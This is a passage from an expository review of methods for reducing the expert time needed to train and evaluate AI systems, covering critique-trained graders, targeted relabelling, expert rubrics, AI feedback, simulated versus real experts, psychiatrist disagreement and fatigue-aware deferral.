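| Fine-tuned, middle budget | Stories | 9,000, then 4,500 per round | About 80% |
| Fine-tuned, largest budget | Stories | 20,000, then 10,000 per round | 100% |
| Fine-tuned, smaller budget | Plans | 3,000, then 1,500 per round | 100% |
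| Fine-tuned, larger budget | Plans | 6,000, then 3,000 per round | 100% |

Rubrics helped the story-writer but not the planner, where an untrained grader given the expert's own instructions did at least as well. On both tasks, nearly all the improvement came before the first rubric update. Writing a rubric takes ten critiques, but choosing between rubrics and checking for over-optimisation takes hundreds.

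Fine-tuning worked much better but needed a large first batch. With a small number of critiques, the story grader agreed less with the expert than it had before training. Tripling the smallest budget brought no further gain on stories, which Ye and Benton attribute mainly to unstable training in later rounds. They ran each method only once or twice, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

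The later rounds seem to matter. In runs restarted from the original model, the story graders from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the first-round grader, which had learned only from critiques of the untrained model's stories, did not. All these graders agreed with the expert about equally well on early stories, and the first one fell behind as the stories changed, so an expert who taught the grader once and left would have had no warning of the problem.

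### Comments or scores?

Ye and Benton also trained a story grader on the expert's scores alone, using as many graded stories as the largest budget in the table. Over-optimisation began within 200 steps in every round. Graders trained on full critiques were much more robust to it, even with less than a sixth as many stories.

A likely reason is that the grader can check other stories for a fault described in a comment, but can't tell from a score of 62 what was wrong.

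In another test, the expert supplied comments without scores. The researchers showed the grader each comment and had it write its own critique and score. They discarded critiques that referred to the comment, then trained the grader to produce the remaining critiques and scores without seeing the comments. This closed about 80% of the gap, as much as training on comments and scores together. A human expert could therefore skip the scores.

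The comparison between comments and scores is flawed because the score-only grader gave a number straight away, while the others wrote a critique first. Some of their advantage may come from that extra reasoning rather than from the expert's comments. Testing a grader that reasons first but learns only from scores would separate the two effects. The expert model also wrote long, specific critiques every time, whereas a busy physician might write two lines.

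### Choosing samples and measuring agreement

Ye and Benton found that carefully selecting which outputs to critique did not produce graders that agreed better with the expert. They compared random choice with two rules: picking the outputs on which the grader's repeated scores varied most, and picking those on which the grader and the expert disagreed most. Two sets of instructions written from the same critiques differed more than the selection rules did on average. The test covered only graders that learn from instructions, which can use just five or ten critiques at a time, so selection might still help when a grader learns from thousands.

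It would save a lot of expert time if a developer could tell in advance whether a grader was good enough to train against. A rough formula suggests how. Let *R* be the expert's score for an output and *A* the amount by which the grader's score exceeds its average for the same prompt. A small training step changes the expert's average score by about

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}[R\,A]$$

where *η* is the size of the step and 𝔼 is the average over prompts and outputs. If the outputs that the grader prefers are also the ones the expert scores highly, the average is positive and training should help.

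In practice, the formula usually predicted improvement even while the expert's scores were falling, perhaps because faults such as incoherence and excessive length can cause a sudden collapse. Agreement was still useful for choosing between similar graders, but measuring it cleanly took about 1,000 graded outputs, as many as some projects could afford in total.

### What a twentieth of the feedback costs

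The claim that fine-tuning can recover about 80% of the gap with up to 20 times fewer expert samples comes from the smallest story budget. The rubric run used about 3,000 samples, roughly 50 times fewer than direct training, so direct training must have used about 150,000. A twentieth of that is 7,500, which matches a first batch of 3,000 plus three rounds of 1,500.

Suppose a human editor reads at 250 words a minute and spends six minutes writing each critique. A 1,000-word story then takes ten minutes.

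| Work | Critiques | Hours | Weeks of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring agreement once | 1,000 | 167 | 4 |
| First batch | 3,000 | 500 | 12.5 |
| Each later round | 1,500 | 250 | 6 |
| First batch and three rounds | 7,500 | 1,250 | 31 |
| Direct training | 150,000 | 25,000 | 625 |

At $150 an hour, the 7,500 critiques would cost $187,500, compared with $3.75 million for direct training. A company could pay that, but the work would take a single editor more than half a year. Research plans would take longer because the expert also has to read the proposal and think about whether the experiment would work. At 30 minutes each, the first batch and one round would take 2,250 hours, which is over a year of a researcher's time.

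The experiments therefore show a large saving, but they started with a very large number of critiques. They don't show what happens with 300, which is closer to what a hospital department or a security team could supply. The early drop in agreement suggests that fine-tuning on so few might do harm, so a rubric would probably be safer.

### Correcting the labels a model probably got wrong

In Xu and colleagues' method, RLTHF ("reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback"), a language model labels all the data and people then correct some of the labels. GPT-4o first chooses the better response in every pair in a dataset. The researchers train a reward model on these labels, then sort the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o.

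Sorting helps because a reward model mostly learns the patterns that most of its labels follow. Where it disagrees with a label, the label is often wrong or the case is difficult. People check a batch of these pairs. The next reward model trains on their answers, each repeated four times for extra weight, and on pairs where the model and the label strongly agreed. Many of the doubtful pairs are left out. After several rounds, the latest reward model labels the whole dataset.

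The reported 6–7% is the share of all comparisons in a dataset that people had to label. That is about 9,700 of the 161,000 pairs in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless set (6%) and about 6,500 of 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries (7%). The labelled pairs all came from a random quarter of each dataset, so people labelled about one in four pairs in that quarter. The 9,700 labels would take about 320 hours at two minutes each, or about 2,400 hours if a physician spent 15 minutes on each.

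The table gives the results of training a small language model on each set of labels. Each figure is the share of comparisons the model won against a version trained only on example responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the comparisons.

| Source of labels | Chatbot replies | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs relabelled | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with targeted pairs relabelled | 58.1% | 62.3% |
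| Human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeted relabelling clearly beat random relabelling with the same number of human answers. It also beat a full set of human labels. Xu and colleagues attribute this second result to leaving noisy pairs out of the reward model's training.

The human answers came from existing datasets, and the researchers edited them before the experiment. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed the labels it disagreed with, which were 25% of the chatbot labels and 20% of the summary labels. They did this because both datasets contain many mistakes, and the reversed labels produced better models. But a project that can afford only 6% of the labels can't use the other 94% to clean them. The reversal also makes the labels easier for a reward model to predict, which probably helps a method that relies on one.

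Both datasets cover ordinary chat and Reddit posts, where GPT-4o already agreed with 75% to 79% of the edited labels. Specialist work could be harder. Some evidence suggests that a weaker start matters little, though. GPT-4o mini began 2.6 to 5.6 percentage points behind GPT-4o, and the difference almost vanished once people had labelled 10% of the data.

Consistent errors by the labelling model are a more serious problem. Suppose it always treats traffic from a company's backup software as harmless, and an intruder uses that software to copy files. The reward model will learn the same rule and agree strongly with the wrong labels, so no analyst will see those alerts. The small check by Xu and colleagues described earlier samples the group with strong agreement, but it covers at most 161 of the 161,000 chatbot pairs. If the mistaken rule affected one pair in 1,000 in that group, the sample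 would have an 85% chance of containing none of them.

RLTHF could also spoil some correct labels. It reverses GPT-4o's label without human review where the reward model disagrees with it most strongly. Most of these labels are probably wrong, but a correct label for an exception to a common pattern would produce much the same disagreement, and RLTHF would reverse it too.

### Rubrics that experts write

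An expert can also write down in advance what a good answer has to contain. A language model then checks each output against the list. If criterion *j* has weight *w*ⱼ, and *c*ⱼ is 1 when the output meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the example of a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood. The rubric has seven criteria. In training, the two essential ones, the right formula and a safe first dose, have a weight of 1 each. Three important criteria have 0.7 each, an optional one has 0.3, and one for avoiding a common error has 0.9, for a total of 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion except the safe dose still scores 4.3 out of 5.3, or 81%. To avoid depending on fixed weights, the researchers also gave the judging model the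 whole rubric and asked for one overall score, which generally worked better.

The largest set of physician-written rubrics they used comes from HealthBench, a test made up of 5,000 health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, or about ten for each conversation and 185 for each physician.

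Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 of these conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the grader had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model from reference answers | 35.9% |

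On these figures, physicians could save time by supplying a good answer to each question and letting a model turn it into a rubric. Rubrics the model wrote without those answers did worse, so the expert's knowledge still mattered.

The two kinds of rubric may not be equally good. GPT-4o mini judged the outputs in both training and testing, so an error that it overlooks would have gone unnoticed in both. In a separate test, removing the model-written criteria about common errors left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that anticipating the most important mistakes is hard for a model and often takes human intuition and expertise. A developer would therefore most need a physician to write the criteria about common errors.

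### How much expert time a rubric takes

A rubric written for one question works for any number of answers to it. Gunjal and colleagues generated 16 answers each time a question came up in training. But each question needs its own rubric. Results were worse when they used one general list of criteria, such as being concise and correct, for every question.

Writing a separate rubric for each prompt takes a lot of time. Experts wrote and reviewed 2,593 criteria for the 101 prompts in *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test for AI systems that carry out online research. Mehta and colleagues at the data supplier Surge AI had experts write 1,000 training prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each. For every prompt, one expert wrote a reference answer and the rubric, and a second reviewed them. The Mercor contractors described earlier took several hours over a similar task. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts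 would take 3,000 hours before review.

Training on these prompts raised the share of criteria met by a 4-billion-parameter model on new prompts by 15.5 percentage points, and raised its scores on two outside tests by 8.4 and 10.1 points. Surge AI has an interest in this result because it sells this kind of work, but the gains on outside tests are harder to explain as the model learning the quirks of one set of rubrics.

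Once a rubric exists, using it costs very little. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on about 320 prompts with expert-curated criteria, in which the judging model cost about $12. The average rubric score rose for three passes through the data and then declined, so somebody still had to decide when to stop training.

Mehta and colleagues have a practical way to catch some grading errors before training. The expert marks a sample answer by hand and checks that the judging model gives the same verdict. The expert then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the model's verdict changes too. A criterion that a poem should avoid alliteration failed this kind of check because the model marked "his heart" as a violation. The expert rewrote the criterion to specify repeated stressed consonants. These checks can find criteria that the model misreads, but not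 ones that the expert forgot to write.

### One rubric for a whole task

A narrow task may need only one rubric. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained at the investment company Vanguard to rewrite questions so that a search system finds the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as keeping the question's meaning and naming the important people or things. A language model then applied these criteria to eight rewrites for each of 79,000 questions, or about 632,000 rewrites. If each expert judgement took ten minutes, all of them together would have taken about 17 hours.

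Graded scores suit the training algorithm, which compares the eight rewrites of a question and learns only from differences between their rewards. With a pass-or-fail reward, it learns nothing when all eight pass or all eight fail. If each rewrite has a probability *p* of passing, that happens with probability

$$p^8+(1-p)^8$$

which is 43% when *p* is 0.1. In a test before training, a pass-or-fail reward separated the rewrites for only 6.5% of questions, and the reward with the rubric did so for about 44%.

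After training with the rubric, the search system found a correct document among its top three results for 74.0% of questions. The figure was 71.9% both with the original questions and after training on a graded measure of search results alone. The experts' criteria therefore produced a modest gain of about two percentage points and took very little expert time.

The experiment provides little evidence about financial expertise, however, because it used general-knowledge questions from the Natural Questions dataset. A check for whether the retrieved documents contained the known answer also made up 55% to 85% of the reward. A project without an answer key would have to rely much more on the rubric.

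Bansal and colleagues warn that any bias or blind spot in a small group's judgements can spread through the trained system. If a type of case makes up 1% of the work, there is a 37% chance that 100 examples will include none of it, and the rubric would then have no guidance on it. Bansal and colleagues also caution that agreement with held-out expert judgements isn't evidence of safety or fairness.

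Some methods learn criteria from work that experts have already published. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a system that looks for rubrics on which expert writing scores much higher than a model's own. It trains the model to meet them, then searches for new rubrics until it can no longer find a clear difference. The researchers used it on sections of academic papers and Wikipedia articles, and on continuations of prize-winning stories. The method needs no new expert time, and the model's writing improved greatly. But its developers say the rubrics don't yet fully capture expert quality and may be biased towards their own model. Finished writing also leaves out the drafts an expert rejected and the reasons for rejecting them.

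### Feedback from a model alone

If a model can apply an expert's criteria, a developer could also leave out the expert and let the model use its own judgement, which is often called AI feedback. How well this works depends heavily on the task. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o's labels were nearly as useful as human ones for Reddit summaries. For chatbot replies, a model trained on GPT-4o's labels won slightly less than half of its comparisons with the same model before that training. Further rounds of training without any human answers hardly changed the accuracy of the labels.

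A stronger grader may reduce the problem. In Ye and Benton's experiments, an untrained grader recovered much more of the gap with Haiku 4.5 than with the smaller Qwen3-8B. The tasks also differed, so the model's ability may not explain all of the difference. Both results also depend on using the expert's scores to decide when to stop. Without an expert, a developer would have to guess when the grader had stopped being useful.

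In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to defend a simulated network of 13 computers. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gave advice during training, and no human expert took part. The simulator already scored the agent by how much damage the attacker did, and the advice was meant to help the agent learn faster from that score.

The software kept a list of moments when an attack had just spread to another computer. After 20 batches of practice, and then after every tenth batch, it sent the language model up to 20 of the worst recent cases. The language model recommended an action for each affected computer, such as removing the malicious software or restoring the machine from a clean copy. If the agent chose a recommended action in a similar situation, it earned a bonus of at most 0.01 points. The finished agent ran without the language model.

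The table gives average scores after 300,000 steps, when the best possible result is close to zero.

| Network and attacker | No advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| First network, direct attack | −25.9 | −22.3 |
| First network, wandering attack | −27.7 | −9.7 |
| Second network, direct attack | −21.5 | −17.9 |
| Second network, wandering attack | −30.4 | −28.6 |

The advice helped most early on. Against the wandering attacker on the second network, the agent with advice scored −98.8 after 100,000 steps, compared with −139.9 without it. By the end, most of that difference had disappeared.

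If only one copy of the simulator was running, a run of 300,000 steps had about 146 batches of 2,048 steps each and needed only 13 requests for advice. A human analyst who spent half an hour on each request could answer all 13 in under seven hours. Martinez and colleagues could therefore have tested a real analyst's advice with little effort and compared it with the language model's.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the language model. If an attack spread to a computer that the latest advice didn't mention, the software automatically gave the full bonus for restoring it. The researchers didn't test a version that always rewarded restoring an infected computer, so this rule might account for part of the gain. They also wrote different instructions for each type of attacker, which supplied some human knowledge.

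The design limits the damage from bad advice because the bonus is small, the agent chooses its own actions, and the simulator's score still penalises an action that lets the attack spread. A working security centre has no such automatic score, so wrong advice to dismiss a type of alert could go uncorrected for a long time.

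## Do results with simulated experts hold for real ones?

Researchers have tested most methods for saving expert time on simulated experts instead of real ones. A proper comparison of two methods takes thousands of answers, which are too expensive to get from experts, so researchers take them from stored labels, a formula or a stronger model. A review of research from 2012 to 2024 on learning from preferences found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than themselves (cited in Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*).

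When researchers have tested methods on both simulated and real people, the method that did better in simulation has usually done better with real people too. The size of the improvement carries over less reliably, and hardly any of the real people were scarce experts.

### What each stand-in leaves out

Jalalvand and colleagues replaced the security analyst with stored correct labels, which are never wrong, late or in dispute. Researchers can add mistakes to such labels. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a common version in which the simulated expert is perfect on some types of image and guesses on the rest. Alves, Leitão and colleagues consider this too simple, because people's mistakes depend on how hard a case is. Their nine simulated fraud analysts make errors that depend on the details of each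 case, but they still had to invent the pattern of errors.

A formula standing in for an expert scores two pieces of behaviour and picks the one with the higher score. Its choices don't reflect anything people care about that its designer left out. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots with each clip's score shown above it. In the kind of comparison the paper illustrates, most of them chose the lower-scoring clip, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. The volunteers could use the scores to settle close cases, so the study probably understates how much people's choices differ from the formula's.

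A stronger language model can both choose and write comments, as the simulated expert did for Ye and Benton, but its only preferences come from its instructions and training. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 plays the user of a robot assistant. Its instructions contain a full profile of the user's preferences and forbid it to invent others. A real user might discover a preference only when the robot does something annoying. The researchers also tested a simulated user who contradicts the profile, but experts' bad answers are seldom deliberate.

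### Adding human faults to a formula

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a set of simulated teachers with human-like faults. They wanted researchers to be able to test algorithms quickly, which they thought real human input would prevent, but they also considered a perfect teacher unrealistic. Their teachers compare two clips of a simulated robot. If *r*ₜ is the true reward at step *t* of a clip with *H* steps, the teacher gives the clip a score of

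$$S=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t$$

and chooses between the clips by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap between their scores multiplied by a number *β*. When *γ* is 1 and *β* is extremely large, the teacher is perfect. Each faulty teacher departs from this in one way.

| Fault | How the program produces it |
|---|---|
| Noisy choices | *β* is 1, so close calls are nearly random |
| Accidental mistakes | It reverses 10% of answers |
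| Short-sightedness | *γ* is 0.9, so a moment ten steps before the end counts 35% as much as the last one |
| Skipped questions | It gives no answer when both clips score below a threshold |
| Ties | It calls the clips equal when their scores are close |

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both performed fairly well when the teacher skipped questions or declared ties, and this even helped on a harder walking task. But both often did poorly when the teacher made mistakes or noisy choices. An algorithm that needs few answers from a perfect teacher can therefore need many more from a fallible one.

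These faults are still guesses about how people behave. Lee and colleagues accept that perhaps no single fault matches real behaviour, and they tested the faults one at a time. Accidental mistakes and noisy choices are random. Only the short-sighted teacher is consistently wrong, and it has a single simple bias. A real expert may consistently differ from the formula in many ways. Researchers still use these teachers, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts all five faults to a task in which users label single clips as good or bad.

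### Checking a simulator against crowd workers

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) checked a simulator much more thoroughly. They built 13 simulated annotators from different language models and instructions, and reversed a quarter of the labels at random during training. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model by several methods, once with simulated labels and once with labels from crowd workers. Each result is a win rate against an older OpenAI model. Simulated annotators judged the models trained on simulated labels, and people judged the models trained on crowd workers' labels.

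The table shows how much each method changed the win rate of the starting model. Each win rate is uncertain by about 1.7 points.

| Method | Change in simulation | Change with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | +10.1 | +10.8 |
| Picking the best of 1,024 responses | +8.3 | +6.4 |
| Training on the picked responses | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| Training on the preferred response in each pair | −0.1 | −6.4 |

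The order is the same in both columns. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 across all the models tested, and 0.94 among only the models that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves. But a developer who relied on the simulator would have expected a five-point gain from the third method and got little or nothing.

The experiment also shows that a simulated annotator can agree well with people and still give misleading results. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with the majority of three crowd workers about as often as another crowd worker did (65% and 66%), but its answers were much more consistent than people's. Models trained on human labels clearly over-optimised, while models trained and tested on GPT-4's answers did not, so a developer who used GPT-4 alone would have trained for too long. Adding disagreement and random errors to the simulator reproduced the over-optimisation.

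Those additions made the labels worse for training a final model. When people judged the results, the model trained on the noisy simulated labels won 43% of comparisons, slightly less than the starting model (44%). The model trained on GPT-4's consistent labels won 50%, and the one trained on human labels won 55%. A simulator designed to behave like people is useful for testing methods, but its labels don't replace human ones for training the final model.

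These results date from 2023 and involve simple instructions and crowd workers. Dubois and colleagues also used a simulator much more capable than the model they were training. For specialist work, researchers would need a simulator that understands the field better than the model does, and experts to check that it does.

### The same method with people and programs

Kharyal and colleagues trained simulated robots from ratings of single movements instead of comparisons. Eight people each gave 100 ratings on one or two tasks. The method did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones, and it beat an earlier method with both. Yet the people rated quite differently from the simulated rater. They used between 4 and 12 rating levels, used some of them for only one movement, and often gave different ratings to movements with similar true scores.

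*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method for training robots from few comparisons. Its average score over seven sets of robot data was 78.6 when a formula gave the answers and 75.5 when people did. The whole fall came from two versions of a walking task, one of which dropped from 108.1 to 90.8, while the average over the other five sets barely changed. The overall average hides this failure on one type of movement, which nobody could have predicted from the simulated results. Two different tasks have identical scores with the formula, which may be a copying error. For the robot-arm tasks, the human answers came from four people with no background in robotics.

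Developers can also reduce the gap by training the people who give the feedback. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), participants learned to judge clips by one of two formulas, and their answers then fitted that formula better than those of untrained participants. Teaching people to judge by regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible, produced better reward functions than teaching them to judge by the sum of rewards, which the Bradley–Terry model for clips assumes. An hour of instruction might be a good use of a specialist's time if it makes later answers easier to learn from, but it could also teach the specialist to ignore things that the formula leaves out.

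### Three psychiatrists, 360 answers

The people in these studies judged tasks that almost anyone can judge. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied real specialists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*. The researchers wrote prompts about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders, and collected 90 responses from each of four language models: GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists practised using the rating scales together for 90 minutes. Each then rated all 360 responses alone on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model had written them.

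The intraclass correlation estimates what share of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses, rather than from differences between raters or from error. Values below 0.40 count as poor. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Scale | Correlation, one rater | Correlation, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
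| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

The psychiatrists disagreed on every topic, most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about responses on ADHD. Ratings typically differed from the average by about 0.60 points for the first two topics and 0.46 for ADHD.

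Interviews afterwards suggested that the experts were applying different standards. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt someone and gave the highest ratings overall. Expert B wanted responses that would keep a person talking and lead them to seek help, since a safe but cold answer might make them close the chat. Expert C thought about users from different cultures with different access to care, and gave a high mark for boundaries only if the model reminded the user that it was an AI, not a professional. Few responses did, so C gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2 for boundaries. On the same scale, Expert A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

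The psychiatrists also pointed out that they couldn't see who was asking or what happened next. A reassuring answer might comfort one person and delay another's treatment for years. Jafari and colleagues therefore doubt that longer discussion would produce a correct answer. They think it might only pressure one expert into giving up a reasonable view.

The statistics probably overstate the problem for systems trained on comparisons. If one psychiatrist rates every response a point higher than another does, they count this as disagreement, even though both psychiatrists would prefer the same response in every pair. Such a steady gap can also push alpha below zero. On boundaries, though, comparisons wouldn't have helped much, because C saw almost no difference between responses.

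The study also had only three raters, all trained in the United States. Each rated every response once, so the study couldn't measure how consistent a psychiatrist's own ratings were. The paper contradicts itself on whether a higher score on the harm scales means more harm or less, so it is unclear whether C was the rater who found the responses most harmful or least harmful.

### What disagreement does to a small budget

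Averaging more experts gives a steadier rating but leaves fewer cases. If *ρ* is the correlation for one rater, the correlation for the average of *k* raters is

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Over all eight scales, *ρ* was 0.269, so it would take five psychiatrists to reach 0.60, the usual threshold for good reliability. It would take 16 on the boundaries scale. A hospital that can afford 900 ratings on one scale could cover 900 cases with one rating each, 180 with five each, or 56 with 16 each.

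The average may also be a standard that no psychiatrist holds. C would fail a response halfway between A and C on boundaries, and A would find it needlessly cautious. Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice for this reason.

With a single expert, all 900 ratings could cover different cases, but the chatbot would learn that expert's view. A chatbot trained on C's ratings would learn to remind people that it is an AI, while one trained on A's might not. If the same expert also marked the tests, the chatbot would probably look consistent, and the developer would have no warning that other psychiatrists disagree.

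As a compromise, three experts could all rate the same 50 cases and divide the other 750 ratings among them. This covers 800 cases and shows where the experts disagree before the developer has spent most of the budget. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their approach before they start and that the developer keep conflicting ratings separate. Cases that divide the experts could then go to a person when the system is in use.

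The hospital could also ask fewer questions about each case. The psychiatrists' ratings of the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, so the second rating added little to the first.

### Experts who get tired

A simulated analyst can work for 2,016 hours without losing concentration, but real experts may become less accurate as they tire. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If a system defers to experts as readily when they are tired as when they are fresh, the answers it gets may be worse than its own.

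Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model an expert who warms up and then tires. If *n* is the number of cases the expert has handled in a session, accuracy first rises from *w*₀ to a peak:

$$w(n)=w_0+(w_{\text{peak}}-w_0)\left(\frac{n}{n_{\text{peak}}}\right)^2$$

After the peak it falls towards a minimum:

$$w(n)=w_{\text{min}}+\frac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{min}}}{1+e^{k(n-n_{\text{mid}})}}$$

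Here *n*ₘᵢ𝒹 marks the middle of the decline and *k* sets how steep it is. One simulated expert starts at 80% accuracy, rises to 95%, then falls towards 50%. The system counts the cases it has deferred so that it can save the expert for those where help matters most. The system was more accurate than earlier deferral methods that sent the expert the same share of cases.

The curves come from research in psychology, but no person took part in the experiment. In the simulation, every deferred case is equally tiring, the expert doesn't recover until the next session, and mistakes don't depend on how hard the case is. An hour spent on one difficult intrusion would add as much to an analyst's fatigue as a glance at a false alarm.

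Mou and colleagues built a system that estimates an expert's current accuracy from the time and from whether recent answers proved correct. They tested it on three simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of real people labelling small photographs, then replayed those people's actual answers.

| Annotator | Gain with simulated answers | Gain with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.3 points | 3.8 points |
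| Second | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Third | 0.9 points | 0.8 points |

The gains over a deferral system that ignores time are closely matched between simulated and real answers, although 200 real answers were too few to confirm the third gain. But the researchers had drawn the simulated experts' accuracy curves from the same 200 answers, so the changes in accuracy over time were bound to match. The replay instead tests whether the gains survive when some images are harder than others. Training also used a simulated answer for each of 45,000 images, 225 times as many as each annotator had given. Most of the benefit came from knowing in advance how accuracy changes over a session, and a hospital would have to measure that for its own doctors.

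For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues copied the average pattern of fatigue among trainee radiologists from a published graph and exaggerated it to make differences between methods easier to see. They caution that nobody has yet tested the system with clinicians.

### The case for simulation

Simulation lets researchers run experiments that would take too much of real experts' time. Lee and colleagues repeated each test ten times, and in one test they allowed the system 2,000 questions per run. Comparing two methods this way with real experts would take 40,000 answers, or 1,333 hours at two minutes each. Because the true score is known in a simulation, they could also measure the results without asking anyone.

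Simulated experts also make comparisons fairer. If two methods learn from different people, the one that performs better may have had a better teacher. With a simulated expert, researchers can give both methods the same teacher and repeat the test years later. Alves and colleagues varied the skills and workloads of their simulated fraud analysts, whereas a bank couldn't reorganise its staff for each test. Their method reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4%.

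These are good reasons to develop methods in simulation and to discard the ones that do badly there, although this may reject methods that would work with people. Some of the 2017 systems learned better from people than from synthetic labels. Simulation is weak evidence for a claim about hours saved, because the simulated expert takes no time to answer and the researchers choose how often it is wrong.

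### A trial that a small team could run

A useful test with experts can be short. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts spent 21 minutes teaching a simulated robot with each of two tools, one for comparing pairs of clips and one for comparing whole groups. The group tool produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions. If the tools were equally good, a result at least that strong would happen by luck about 17% of the time. All but one of the experts gave more preferences with the group tool, an advantage that wouldn't have shown up if the number of preferences had been fixed.

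A security team could do something similar with an active querying method. For example, five analysts could each spend two hours a week (5% of their working time) reviewing alerts for five weeks, at four minutes per alert.

| Work | Hours | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and practice | 5 | Not used |
| Alerts chosen by the method | 15 | 225 |
| Alerts chosen at random | 15 | 225 |
| Random alerts for testing | 12 | 180 |
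| Second opinions on test alerts | 3 | 45 |

The researchers would train one system on the chosen alerts and another on the random ones. Fixing the hours instead of the number of answers makes the comparison fair, because an active method may pick alerts that take longer. If those alerts took six minutes each, the method would get only 150 answers. Analysts should switch between the two kinds of alert within each session, so that tiredness affects both equally, and shouldn't know which kind they are judging. The researchers would then report accuracy after every few expert hours.

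They could also retrain both systems on the same alerts with stored labels in place of the analysts' answers. This takes no expert time and would show how far the simulated result was from the real one. The second opinions, 45 in all, would measure how often analysts agree, to within about 12 percentage points.

A trial of this size could detect a large difference in accuracy but not a small one. Suppose that on 40 of the 180 test alerts, exactly one of the two systems agrees with the analyst. If the active method agrees on 28 of them and the random one on 12, their accuracy differs by about nine points, and chance would produce a difference that large about 2% of the time. If the split is 24 to 16, the difference is about four points, and chance would produce it 27% of the time.

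At a centre where one alert in 10,000 is linked to a real attack, the 180 random alerts would probably include none. The team should add confirmed incidents from its own records and report those results separately. It already knows the right answers for these incidents, so testing on them would take none of the analysts' time.
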